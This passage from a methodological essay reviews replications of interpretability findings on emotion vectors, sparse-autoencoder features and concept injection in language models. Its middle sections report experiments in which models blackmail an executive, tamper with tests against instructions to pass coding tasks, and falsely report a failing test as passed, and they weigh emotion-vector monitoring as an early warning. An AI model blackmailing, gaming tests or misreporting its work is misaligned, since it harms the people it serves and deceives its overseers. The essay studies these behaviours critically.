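Hollowell followed every step that Anthropic had disclosed but used Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model not trained as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200. The first component again correlated with valence, at 0.72. The second correlated with arousal at 0.67, slightly above the original figure, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated because he required each axis to be stable across layers and across smaller sets of emotions. Arousal appeared only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included.

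Hollowell's caution looks justified. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports the same correlations for six Gemma 2 models. The valence correlations stayed between 0.711 and 0.777, but the arousal correlations ranged from 0.363 to 0.668. If Hollowell had only compared his number with the original, he would have declared the replication a success when that result depends on the choice of model.

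Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and nine stories per emotion instead of about 1,200. The best layer in each model gave a correlation with valence of 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma, against 0.81 for Claude at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Picking the best of 31 or 40 layers favours the smaller models, so 0.83 is not evidence that Gemma matches Claude.

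The correlation depended heavily on the layer. In Apertus it was near zero in the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma it peaked early. With one set of stories it dropped to almost nothing by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. A group that copied Anthropic's choice of depth might well have reported that valence did not replicate in Gemma.

The return of valence should probably not raise confidence in the rest of the finding by much. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with valence in Gemma's token embeddings, which come before the first layer. He also cites earlier work that found valence among the leading components of simple word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from how words occur together. Any model that learns from human writing is likely to put pleasant words near one another, whether or not a desperation vector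 influences blackmail.

### A missing opposition that may come from the method

Jeong reports that the geometry did not replicate. He extracted vectors for 20 emotions from small open models, and opposites such as happy and sad did not have a negative cosine similarity in any of them. The lowest value for happy and sad was 0.322. He suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organize emotions by valence.

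But his vectors come from a different subtraction. He describes Anthropic's method as subtracting a neutral baseline and does the same, while the formula above subtracts the average over all emotions. Suppose that neutral text has the activation (0, 0), happy text (2, 1) and sad text (2, −1), so that the first number registers that a text is emotional at all. Subtracting the neutral baseline changes nothing, and the cosine between happy and sad is

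(2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.6.

Subtracting the average of the two emotions, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The same activations therefore show the emotions as strongly opposed under only one of the two methods.

The example also shows a weakness in the original measure. Subtracting the average vector from each emotion vector makes them sum to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosines whatever the model represents. With two emotions, the cosine is always −1. Negative cosines are informative only when there are many emotions and the negative pairs are the ones people regard as opposites.

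Van der Ben and colleagues found valence in an 8-billion-parameter model, about the size of the largest models from which Jeong extracted vectors. This suggests that model size is not the whole explanation. Recalculating Jeong's cosines after subtracting the average over his 20 emotions could settle most of the question without a new experiment.

### Steering tone, preferences and judgements

Adding an emotion vector changes how even small models write. Jeong steered nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters and used a separate classifier to label the emotion of the text. The classifier detected a shift in the expected direction in 37 of 40 comparisons. In GPT-2, the smallest model, increasing the strength of the "calm" vector from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041. These experiments tested only tone and did not include random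 directions for comparison. At higher strengths, the Llama and Qwen models produced incoherent text.

Anthropic measured Claude's preferences by having it choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and converting the choices to Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with the emotion vectors that were more active on preferred activities also made activities more attractive to Claude. Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with newly written code and a full set of 205,200 stories.

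Hong's vectors passed most of the tests of content. The intended vector matched best for 9 of 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, and the "afraid" vector grew stronger as a user's stated dose of a painkiller rose to dangerous levels. But steering shifted preferences in the expected direction for only three of 35 emotions. Steering with pleasant emotions tended to make activities less attractive, and steering with unpleasant ones tended to make them more attractive.

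One of Hong's success criteria would have concealed this. It required the correlation between a vector's usual association with preference and its steering effect to exceed 0.4 in absolute value. The correlation was −0.962, against 0.85 for Claude, so it passed, and Hong describes it as confirming "robust causal structure". The result does suggest that different emotions have reliably different effects in Llama, but it fails to replicate Anthropic's claim, which was about the direction of those effects.

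The effects were also much smaller. Steering with "blissful" raised Claude's scores by 212 points on average, while steering with "content", the nearest equivalent in Hong's set, lowered Llama's by 4.6. Hong points out that Llama's scores span a narrower range, about 690 points compared with about 2,500 for Claude. The narrower range explains less than a fourfold difference, but the effects differ in size by a factor of 46.

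The most complete positive result comes from models that process images as well as text. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six emotions from stories and from pictures in three such models. They then steered with these vectors while the model processed photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, adding an emotion's vector raised the log-probability of that emotion by 4.96 and lowered the log-probability of the other five by 1.43 on average. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steering changed the model's answer about emotion on 47% of faces but its answer about gender on only 2%, so the vectors did not simply disrupt its processing of the whole image.

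Xing and colleagues also removed the space spanned by the six vectors. This damaged the model's ability to recognize emotions much more than removing a random space of the same size, which is evidence that the model uses these directions even without steering. Their geometric results are less informative than their steering results because, with only six emotions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. They also showed only that the model uses a representation for recognizing emotion in faces, and this task is very different from an assistant's decision to blackmail an executive.

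### Blackmail and cheating

Only one outside group appears to have repeated the blackmail test. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Gemma 4 31B, with 100 trials per condition according to the accompanying data release, *Gemotions*. The unsteered model blackmailed in 86% of trials. Adding "desperate" gave 89%, subtracting "calm" gave 91% and adding "calm" gave 82%.

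The result is too weak to count as either a success or a failure, although the write-up presents the nine-point spread as a demonstration that the vectors influence behaviour. The standard error of the difference between 91% and 82% is almost five points, so the gap falls just short of the usual 5% significance threshold. The three-point difference between "desperate" and no steering could easily be due to chance. All the changes are in the expected direction, but that would happen about one time in twelve even if steering had no effect. The experiment also didn't include steering along a random direction for comparison.

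*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of cheating. It gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, which the model could pass only by tampering with the tests against instructions. On one task the model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a desperation direction cut this to 64%, while subtracting a random direction left it unchanged. On another task, where the model cheated in 41% of runs, adding the desperation direction raised the rate to 83%. The paper independently reproduces the finding that desperation affects misaligned behaviour, in a model from another company.

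The effect reappeared on two tasks, but it was only partly specific to desperation. Subtracting the nostalgia vector, which should be unrelated to failing tests, also lowered cheating, from 97% to 83%. Subtracting desperation lowered cheating by 33 points, but 14 of those points might be an effect of subtracting any emotion vector.

In Qwen, a broad unpleasant mood seems to drive cheating more than desperation in particular, which also casts some doubt on the label. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues mainly studied a direction built from stories about tasks that were going badly. Subtracting it reduced cheating to 39%, further than subtracting the desperation direction did. They split their direction into a part that 53 emotion directions could account for and a remainder. At equal strength, subtracting the emotional part brought cheating down to 33%, and subtracting the remainder brought it to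 70%. The emotional part resembled the direction for "desperate", but also those for "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated".

Steering against the task direction at twice the strength used above eliminated cheating, but for a less welcome reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly claimed that a failing test had passed, and it had no reason to cheat if it believed it had succeeded. The cheating rate alone would have made this look like the best result in the study.

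In Gemma 4 31B, steering towards or away from desperation had no effect on a different task, in which the model could copy a competitor's work. The table shows what the studies recovered. Its specificity column covers comparisons with random or unrelated directions.

| Study and model | Content | Effect on tone, preferences or judgements | Effect on misaligned behaviour | Specificity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
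| Hollowell, Gemma 2 27B | Valence recovered, arousal not | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Van der Ben and colleagues, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B | Valence recovered at some layers, arousal weak | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Jeong, small open models | Emotions distinguishable, opposites not opposed | Recovered for tone | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
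| Hong, Llama 3.1 8B | Recovered | Not recovered for preferences (wrong direction) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Xing and colleagues, three vision-language models | Valence recovered, arousal varies | Recovered for judging faces | Not tested | Recovered | Recovered for recognizing emotion |
| *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, Gemma 4 31B | Valence recovered, arousal not | Not tested | Inconclusive for blackmail | Not tested | Not tested |
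| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | Not tested | Not tested | Recovered for cheating on two tasks | Partly recovered | Not tested |
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B | Not tested | Not tested | Not recovered on one task | Not tested | Not tested |

Most of the successes are in the content column, where success was most likely. Anthropic's proposal to monitor emotion vectors for early warnings of misbehaviour depends on the last column, because a monitor is useful only if the vector becomes stronger before an unsteered model misbehaves. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tracked their task direction in unsteered runs. In Qwen, it began to separate cheating runs from honest failures about five turns before the model cheated, but in GPT-OSS-20B it was just as high in honest failures as in cheating runs. Even in Qwen, the natural rise was only about a tenth of the smallest steering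 change that had cut cheating to 39%, so the steering results probably overstate how much the direction contributes to ordinary cheating.

### The same pattern with sparse autoencoders

Ronge and colleagues' work on Llama 3.1 is also a partial replication. The effect claim held for some SAE features, but the results were sensitive to the steering layer, strength and context. The content claim was less well supported, since one feature confused coffee with coffins.

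A 2026 workshop study looked in a 27-billion-parameter model for a feature that earlier work had linked to whether a model recognizes an entity, such as a person or place. The feature reappeared with an AUROC of 0.814, which is the probability that it is stronger on a randomly chosen positive case than on a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But steering with the feature did not improve the model's calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right.

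The same study trained a plain probe on the activations, and it reached 0.887, outperforming the SAE feature. The larger model therefore represents recognition in a readable form, so the lack of such a representation cannot explain the failure to improve calibration. The remaining explanations are that the feature captures too little of the information, that the model does not use the information to set its confidence, or that steering is the wrong way to exploit it. Steering with the probe's direction would help separate the first explanation from the other two.

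### Blaming the new model

When part of a finding fails to reappear, a critic can argue as follows.

1. If the claim is true, the effect should occur in this model.
2. If the effect occurred in this model, this test would probably have detected it.
3. The test did not detect it.
4. So the claim is probably false.

The argument is valid, so defenders of the original finding have to reject one of the first two premises. They can say that the new model differs in some way that matters, or that the new method was too weak or too different. Either reply may be correct. Models can differ in several ways at once. The two in Hollowell's comparison came from different model families and different developers, and only one had been trained as an assistant.

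A reply to a partial replication is useful, rather than an excuse, if it names a difference between the studies and predicts what will happen when someone changes it. Van der Ben and colleagues provide a good example. Their correlations with arousal were weak, and one possible cause was the stories from which they extracted the vectors. They ran both models, Apertus and Gemma, on two sets of stories, one written by each model. Neither model's correlation exceeded 0.21 with the stories Apertus wrote, but both exceeded 0.40 with Gemma's. The stories clearly mattered for both models, but they did not explain the whole shortfall, since the best correlation was still 0.45, compared with 0.66 for Claude.

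Hong's explanation for his reversed steering effects is also testable, and his own data count against it. He attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, which he says causes pleasant emotions to make the model prefer helpful activities a little more and unsafe ones much less, so its average preference falls. But in an earlier, smaller run on the same model, with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, all ten of the emotions he checked had effects in the expected direction. Safety training was the same in both runs, so although it may be part of the explanation, something that changed between them must also be involved.

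The high starting rate does not by itself explain why steering had so little effect in the blackmail test on Gemma. The write-up attributes the result to that rate, because a model that already blackmails 86% of the time has little room to do it more. But in Claude, adding "desperate" raised the rate from 22% to 72%, which multiplied the odds of blackmail by about nine. The same increase in odds would have taken Gemma from 86% to about 98%. The observed rate was 89%, and with 100 trials its margin of error extends only to about 94%. There was also ample room for a decrease, yet adding "calm" lowered Gemma's rate by only four points, whereas it eliminated blackmail in Claude. However, steering need not multiply the odds equally in different models, and it may just have been too gentle in this test.

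Other replies have not yet been tested. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that desperation had no effect on Gemma in the copying task because the instructions left it unclear whether opening the competitor's file was forbidden, so the model was not knowingly cheating. If they are right, desperation should have an effect when the instructions explicitly forbid opening the file. A defender of SAEs could argue that Ronge and colleagues' dictionaries were too small, since the largest dictionary for Claude had about a thousand times as many features. In that case, a larger SAE trained on the same Llama layer should separate coffee from coffins.

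A reply to a failed replication merely protects the original claim if it means that no result could count against that claim. "Claude is a different model" applies to every replication that outsiders can run, so it would excuse any failure and disqualify any success. Someone who dismisses Gemma's weak blackmail result for this reason can't then cite Gemma's valence axis as support for the emotion vectors in Claude. Outsiders can't investigate further in this case because the snapshot that blackmailed people was never released. The reply may still be correct, but relying on it reduces the claim to one about a single unreleased model.

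According to Hollowell, Anthropic's researchers expect their broad findings to hold in other models while the details vary. This commits them to something, but it is unclear how much. Valence is presumably a broad finding, but if a good test on an open model found that desperation has no effect on blackmail, it is unclear whether that would contradict a broad finding or only change a detail. The researchers could say which before anyone runs the test. A good test would need a model that blackmails about half the time without steering, and comparisons with random directions and an unrelated emotion. It would also need about 390 trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points, nearly four times as many as the test on Gemma used.

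## When two methods count as independent evidence

The university group in the invented case now trains a probe on its open model and finds a direction for flattery. It also searches a public SAE for the same model and finds a flattery feature. Steering with either makes the model praise bad poems. The group has two reasons to believe its claim, unless both methods have picked out long replies instead of flattery.

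Triangulation means testing one claim by several methods that are unlikely to err in the same way. Munafò and Davey Smith recommended it in *Nature* in 2018. According to a notice from the European Association of Science Editors, they cite estimates that only around 40% of published findings replicate reliably, and add that replication alone is not enough. They want researchers to approach a question in several ways with unrelated assumptions and weaknesses, because results that agree across such approaches are less likely to be artefacts. It is hard to ensure that the weaknesses are unrelated, since two methods can look very different and still err in the same way.

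### Why agreement counts

If a phenomenon is real, it helps to cause the results of every method that can detect it, and each method adds errors of its own. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, argue that agreement supports a claim to the extent that these errors have separate causes. Let H be the claim and E₁ and E₂ the two results. In the ideal case,

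P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H),

and the same equation holds if H is false. In other words, once we know whether the claim is true, learning the first result doesn't help us predict the second. Each result then supports the claim as much as it would have done alone.

The equation tends not to hold when H is false. If the flattery claim is wrong because both features track length, a positive result from the probe makes a positive result from the SAE very likely.

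Whether two methods are independent also depends on the claim. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, while magnetoencephalography tracks the tiny currents of active neurons, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake about which brain area is active. But with either scanner, researchers who infer what that area does have to assume that particular functions happen in particular places. Similarly, human raters and a language-model judge can check each other on how much praise a reply contains, but neither can reveal that the group steered with a length feature.

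A second measurement of the same experiment may add less evidence than it seems to. Kuorikoski and Marchionni discuss economists' games in which people give up money to punish an unfair partner. Scanning the players' brains during the game provides poor independent evidence about their motives, because anything else in the set-up that provoked them would also have affected the scans. Giving the players a drug that changes their emotional responses is more useful, because it alters one link in the supposed chain from unfairness to punishment.

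### Objections to triangulation

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga doubts that scientists can tell when methods are independent. As Kuorikoski and Marchionni present his view, two methods are independent if their problematic assumptions are independent of each other, but nobody has a general way to identify those assumptions. They reply that scientists don't need one, because support comes in degrees and ruling out one likely shared error helps even if others remain. Researchers can also investigate particular errors by experiment. For example, neuroscientists long distrusted functional MRI because they did not fully understand the physics of its signal. They became convinced when an experiment electrically stimulated a macaque's brain and found a corresponding change in the images.

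Interpretability researchers could do something similar with a small model trained to use a known variable. If a probe and an SAE both detected the variable, and produced different false alarms when it was absent, their agreement about a larger model would be stronger evidence.

Stegenga also worries that results from very different methods are hard to compare. Kuorikoski and Marchionni answer that the results only have to vary together when researchers manipulate the target. This is a good answer for two measures of one property, but many pairs of interpretability results don't measure the same property. A probe's accuracy at detecting flattery is evidence about the content claim, while the result of a steering experiment is evidence about the effect claim, so both results may be right without supporting the same claim.

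Finally, methods often disagree, and scientists rarely have a rule for combining the results. Kuorikoski and Marchionni largely concede this. They say researchers should be only as confident as their ability to weigh the methods allows, and should suspend judgement if they cannot weigh the methods at all.

Robert Hudson's blunter objection is too hasty, as some arithmetic shows. He argues that if one method is reliable, we don't need the others, and if none is, adding more bad methods achieves nothing.

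Suppose researchers want to know which of four concepts a direction follows: flattery, politeness, enthusiasm or length. The right answer is flattery. Each of three methods returns it with probability 1/3 and returns each wrong concept with probability 2/9. The researchers accept any answer that at least two methods give, and if all three differ they pick one of the three at random. At least two methods are right with probability 7/27. With probability 8/27, all three differ and one of them is right, and the random pick then succeeds one time in three. The total is

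7/27 + (8/27) × (1/3) = 29/81,

or about 36%, compared with 33% for each method alone. The gain is small, but with more and more methods the most common answer becomes almost certain to be right.

Agreement between methods can help even if only one of them works. Suppose that one method is always right and two others guess evenly among four concepts. If researchers accept any answer that at least two methods give, and pick one of the three answers at random when all differ, they will be right 9/16 of the time, or about 56%. If they instead chose one method at random and stuck with it, they would be right half of the time. Researchers who know which method works should use only that one, but they usually don't know. W. E. B. Du Bois faced this problem in the 1890s when he estimated household incomes in Philadelphia. He used several sources, including what families told him and how their homes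 looked, and had doubts about all of them.

Both calculations assume that the methods address the same question, that the right answer is on the list and that the errors are independent. The first also assumes that each method favours the right answer over any particular wrong one, and the second that the bad methods scatter their answers. If the two bad methods both respond to length, they outvote the good one every time. Relying on agreement is then worse than choosing one method at random, which would still be right a third of the time.

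### What two studies can share

Two studies can differ in their researchers, model, data, feature-finding method, intervention or scoring. Changing one of these does not correct errors in the others.

| Part | Error that changing it can expose | How studies have shared it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Expectations, habits and unreported choices | Berg and colleagues work at AE Studio, where *Exploitation Without Deception* also began. |
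| Model | A quirk of one set of weights | Berg and colleagues and *The Secret Agenda* steered the same Llama model. |
| Data | Something that accompanies the concept in the texts | Anthropic and Hollowell both extracted emotion vectors from stories that Claude wrote. |
| Feature-finding method | A bias in how the method turns activations into features | Berg and colleagues and *The Secret Agenda* took features from one Goodfire SAE. |
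| Intervention | A reaction to artificial activations | Anthropic, Jeong and Hong all added emotion vectors to activations. |
| Scoring | A judge's bias | Berg and colleagues and Venkatesh and Kurapath used language models as judges. |

A new team is the easiest change for readers to notice, but a team that downloads the same SAE and uses the same judge will inherit any wrong label or biased score. The choice of data can affect the result more than the choice of model, as it did for arousal when van der Ben and colleagues tried two sets of stories.

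Most of these studies also assume that a concept is a direction. Suppose that flattering replies have activations of (1, −1) or (−1, 1), while plain replies have (1, 1) or (−1, −1), all equally common. Both sets average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. A linear probe fitted in the usual way also gets weights of zero. Both methods therefore find no flattery feature, although the activations distinguish the replies perfectly. An SAE could do better, because it doesn't need a single direction to separate the two sets and might learn a feature for each of the four activation patterns.

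### Two methods, one set of texts

In the earlier example, the number representing flattery is 1 higher in flattering replies than in plain ones, and the number representing length is 5 higher, so the difference of means is (1, 5). If the two numbers vary equally and independently within each set, a standard linear classifier will also have weights proportional to (1, 5). The two methods therefore agree, with a cosine similarity of 1. Their shared direction has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with pure length, (0, 1), but only 0.20 with pure flattery, (1, 0).

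An SAE can avoid this mistake during training because it learns without labels. Suppose it has learned one feature for flattery alone and another for length alone. The group still has to decide which one is the flattery feature. If it picks the one whose strength differs most between the flattering and the plain replies, it will pick length, which differs by 5, over flattery, which differs by 1, and three methods will then agree on the wrong answer.

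Collecting flattering and plain replies of equal length would expose the error. The difference of means would then be (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.20 with the old direction. In this case, applying one method to two sets of texts is a better test than applying three methods to the same set.

### Features from different seeds

Researchers can also check a feature by training the SAE again from another seed. The second run differs very little from the first, since both use the same model, training texts and objective. If the feature recurs, it was probably not an accident of the starting weights, but it may still reflect a peculiarity of the texts.

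Many features fail even the modest test of reappearing when an SAE is retrained with a different random seed. When Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues describe individual features as unstable but the subspaces that groups of features span as reproducible. A subspace contains every combination of a set of directions.

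Two SAEs trained with different seeds can learn features that don't match individually but span the same subspace. For example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No feature in the first has a close match in the second, since the cosines never exceed 0.71. But both pairs span the same plane, and removing both features of either pair removes everything in that plane. A claim that the plane matters for flattery could therefore hold across seeds, but a claim that (1, 0) is the flattery feature could not, because the second SAE represents flattery only as a mixture of two features. Causal feature claims are usually about individual features.

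Even a close match may not behave like the original. Researchers usually match features by cosine similarity, which ignores how strongly the model responds to the part where two directions differ. Take d = (1, 0) and d′ = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. Suppose that the behaviour rises by 1 for each unit of the first number and falls by 2 for each unit of the second. Adding d raises the behaviour by 1. Adding d′ changes it by

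0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.4.

The two features are similar enough to count as a match, but they push the behaviour in opposite directions. This can happen only if the model is more sensitive to the difference between the features than to what they share, so it may be rare, but cosine similarity alone can't rule it out.

Matched features can also have different effects when ablated because their encoders may respond on different tokens, even if their directions are almost identical. Ablating an SAE feature means clamping it to 0, which changes nothing on tokens where the feature was already inactive, so the two ablations would affect different parts of the text. To find out whether the two features have the same causal effect, researchers have to ablate both on the same prompts and compare the outputs. Ablating unmatched pairs in the same way would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

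### Injecting concepts into Claude

Several groups have followed up one finding in different ways, so we can see how much their agreement is worth. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic paper, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded the activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He added this vector to the activations, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the reply.

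Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly identified it in about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, the standard Claude models gave no false reports in 100 trials. The 20% figure counts only trials in which the model both detected and named the thought, so it isn't comparable with a rate for detection alone.

Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. The vectors did not make Claude say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in the main experiment. Even then, Claude reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. To test whether Claude was claiming detection as a pretext for mentioning the concept, Lindsey used a prompt that invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected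 nothing. The success rate was still 18% over 50 trials.

These controls address specificity, but they don't show whether the result depends on Claude, on Lindsey's vectors or on the judge, which was another Claude model.

### Reading probabilities instead of replies

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed several parts of the method at once. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, and obtained their vectors by principal component analysis of paired prompts. They injected a vector only while the model processed a prewritten opening exchange, and removed it before asking about it. The model therefore could not infer the injection from its own odd replies. Any report of the injection had to come from the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens.

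The researchers then measured the probability of "yes" directly. With a plain prompt, injection raised it from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Reading a probability at the output is hardly a different method from sampling replies. If "yes" has a probability of 0.3%, ordinary sampling will produce it about three times in a thousand. Reading the probability directly removes sampling noise and the need for a judge, but it would repeat any error in the injection or the question. The logit lens differs more from sampling. It converts activations from intermediate layers into token probabilities as if those layers were the last. Under injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the final layers. Researchers who only sampled replies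 to the plain prompt would have missed this.

The controls gave mixed results. Injection hardly affected questions with obvious answers, and random noise of the same length had almost no effect. But injection shifted answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, it shifted these answers more than answers to questions about injection. Some of the effect may therefore be a general response to uncertainty.

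The prompt's effect did not generalize either. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same explanatory document reduced balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates with and without injection) from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance.

### Detecting without naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, stayed closer to the original. They built on an existing open-source replication and followed Lindsey's prompt and method for making vectors, but used 821 words instead of 50. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. The rate of correctly naming the injected word peaked at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama 50, so their actual rates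 of false reports could still be as high as about 10% and 6%.

When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but cannot identify it, and then guess. They also argue that a mechanism sensitive to content would produce wrong guesses related to the injected word.

Their scoring weakens this last argument. They told the judge, Claude 3 Haiku, to count any guess close in meaning as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning", so few related guesses could appear among the wrong answers. The many wrong guesses of "apple" are still hard to explain if the model could read the injected concept reliably.

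Their other experiments are better evidence that detection and naming differ. When they placed the injected word in the model's earlier reply, correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped injecting before Qwen began to answer, detection barely changed, but for injections at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Correct names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. For injections at layer 35, the averages were about 43 and 12 words into the reply.

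As a control, Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen a transcript in which a researcher asks another model about an injection, then asked Qwen whether that model had received one. Qwen had no evidence either way, so a yes would reflect bias. At many layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself. At some early layers, it said yes about the other model much less often. An earlier version of the paper took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state, an interpretation Lederman and Mahowald have since revised.

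But the transcript also made the prompt much longer. When Lederman and Mahowald wrote similarly long prompts about Qwen itself, reports of detection in the early layers were also low. A short prompt about another model produced far more yes answers than the long one, though often fewer than the original question about Qwen. Lederman and Mahowald say they are now less confident that the model has direct access. Repeating the original control in ten more models would not have revealed the problem, because every repetition would have changed both the subject and the length.

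Bias explains some of the remaining effect. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen claimed to have hands it could feel, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the detection rate at the same layer, so bias does not explain all of the remaining effect.

### A mechanism and some null results

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also from March 2026, investigates the components responsible. In Gemma3-27B, it describes features in the layers soon after the injection that respond to many different vectors. These suppress later features that produce a default "no". Naming the injected concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

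The study also tested whether detection occurred only because some vectors pointed towards "yes". If so, at most one of two opposite vectors should trigger it. But for 23.3% of pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain.

The results depended on training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about as often in trials without one (42.3%) as in trials with one. OLMo-3.1-32B could first tell the two kinds of trial apart after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. The study's method is quite different from asking a model questions and scoring its replies, but the people and the vectors are less independent, because Lindsey is a co-author and the study uses his recipe for the vectors.

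Negative results are hard to interpret when the effect depends so much on settings. In Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald reported results for strengths of 7 to 10. They excluded strengths between 3 and 6 from their main results, where detection was substantially lower, below 25% even at the best layer. Someone who had tried only the lower range might have concluded that the finding didn't hold in Llama. But choosing strengths partly by their detection rate makes the reported rates higher than an average over all strengths.

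A null result for another model may have a similar explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel did not reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-72B. When Pearson-Vogel's group tested the same model, balanced accuracy was 55% without a document and between 79% and 94% with one. The two groups may have got different results because they used different prompts. Running each group's prompts in the other's experiment would test this.

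### What the agreement supports

| Study | Models | Vectors | Scoring | Detection | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude | Word minus average of other words | Claude Sonnet 4 | About 20% with correct naming, in Opus 4.1 | Included in the detection figure |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with smaller tests on two others | Principal component of paired prompts | Token probabilities | 0.3% or 39.9%, depending on the document | Above chance for most of nine listed concepts |
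| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B | Lindsey's recipe | Claude 3 Haiku | Up to 53.9% and 31.7% | Up to 13.9% and 12.9% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Mainly Gemma3-27B | Lindsey's recipe | A language model | 10.8% at strength 2 | 4.6% with detection, at strength 2 |

All four studies found that injection can make a model trained as an assistant more likely to report an injection. A quirk of Claude cannot explain this, and neither can a lenient judge, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not use a judge. The studies also used different vectors, which makes it less likely that the effect depends on one way of making them. The rates vary so much with the model, prompt and injection strength that there is no reason to expect the original 20% elsewhere.

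The studies agree less about naming the injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen to choose from a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read the answer from its internal probabilities. They measured mutual information, which here ranges from 0 bits, if the choice reveals nothing about the injected concept, to 3.17 bits, if it reveals everything. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Prompts that gave better identification also tended to give better detection (a correlation of 0.68), which suggests that the two depend on a common ability. But the two larger models showed no significant correlation, and even in the first model, identification was best with a prompt for which detection was at chance.

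Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Choosing from nine options is easier than naming a concept unaided, and a trace of the concept may be enough to influence the choice. Lederman and Mahowald object that such a trace shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognizes them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

All of these detection results depend on an injected vector. Adding a vector can produce activations that ordinary text rarely or never produces, and a model might respond to the disturbance without being able to report anything about its usual states. Testing more models, or using more judges and readouts, would not rule this out. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably distinguish an injection from a matched change to the input, which suggests a general response to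 anomalies. The agreement between these results is fairly good evidence that some models can report some interventions, but much weaker evidence that they can report what normally happens inside them.

Lindsey ran one experiment in which the state arose without the artificial disturbance of an injection. He told Claude to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the activations matched that word's vector. The match was stronger than when he told Claude not to think about the word. However, this tests whether instructions can change an internal state, not whether the model can report one.

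A closer test would use ordinary text to put the model in a particular state, confirm that state from the activations, and then ask the model about it. But the model might infer the answer from the text, which is the problem injection was meant to avoid. Researchers would need texts that produce different internal states without revealing which state they produce.

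## How far a replication should move confidence

Suppose the laboratory in the invented case has published its chatbot's weights. An outside group repeats the flattery experiment with new poems, and turning up the feature again produces more praise. How much more confident should a reader now be that the feature causes flattery? Bayes' rule gives an answer if the reader can say how probable the new result was if the claim is true, and how probable it was if the claim is false. In odds form, the rule is

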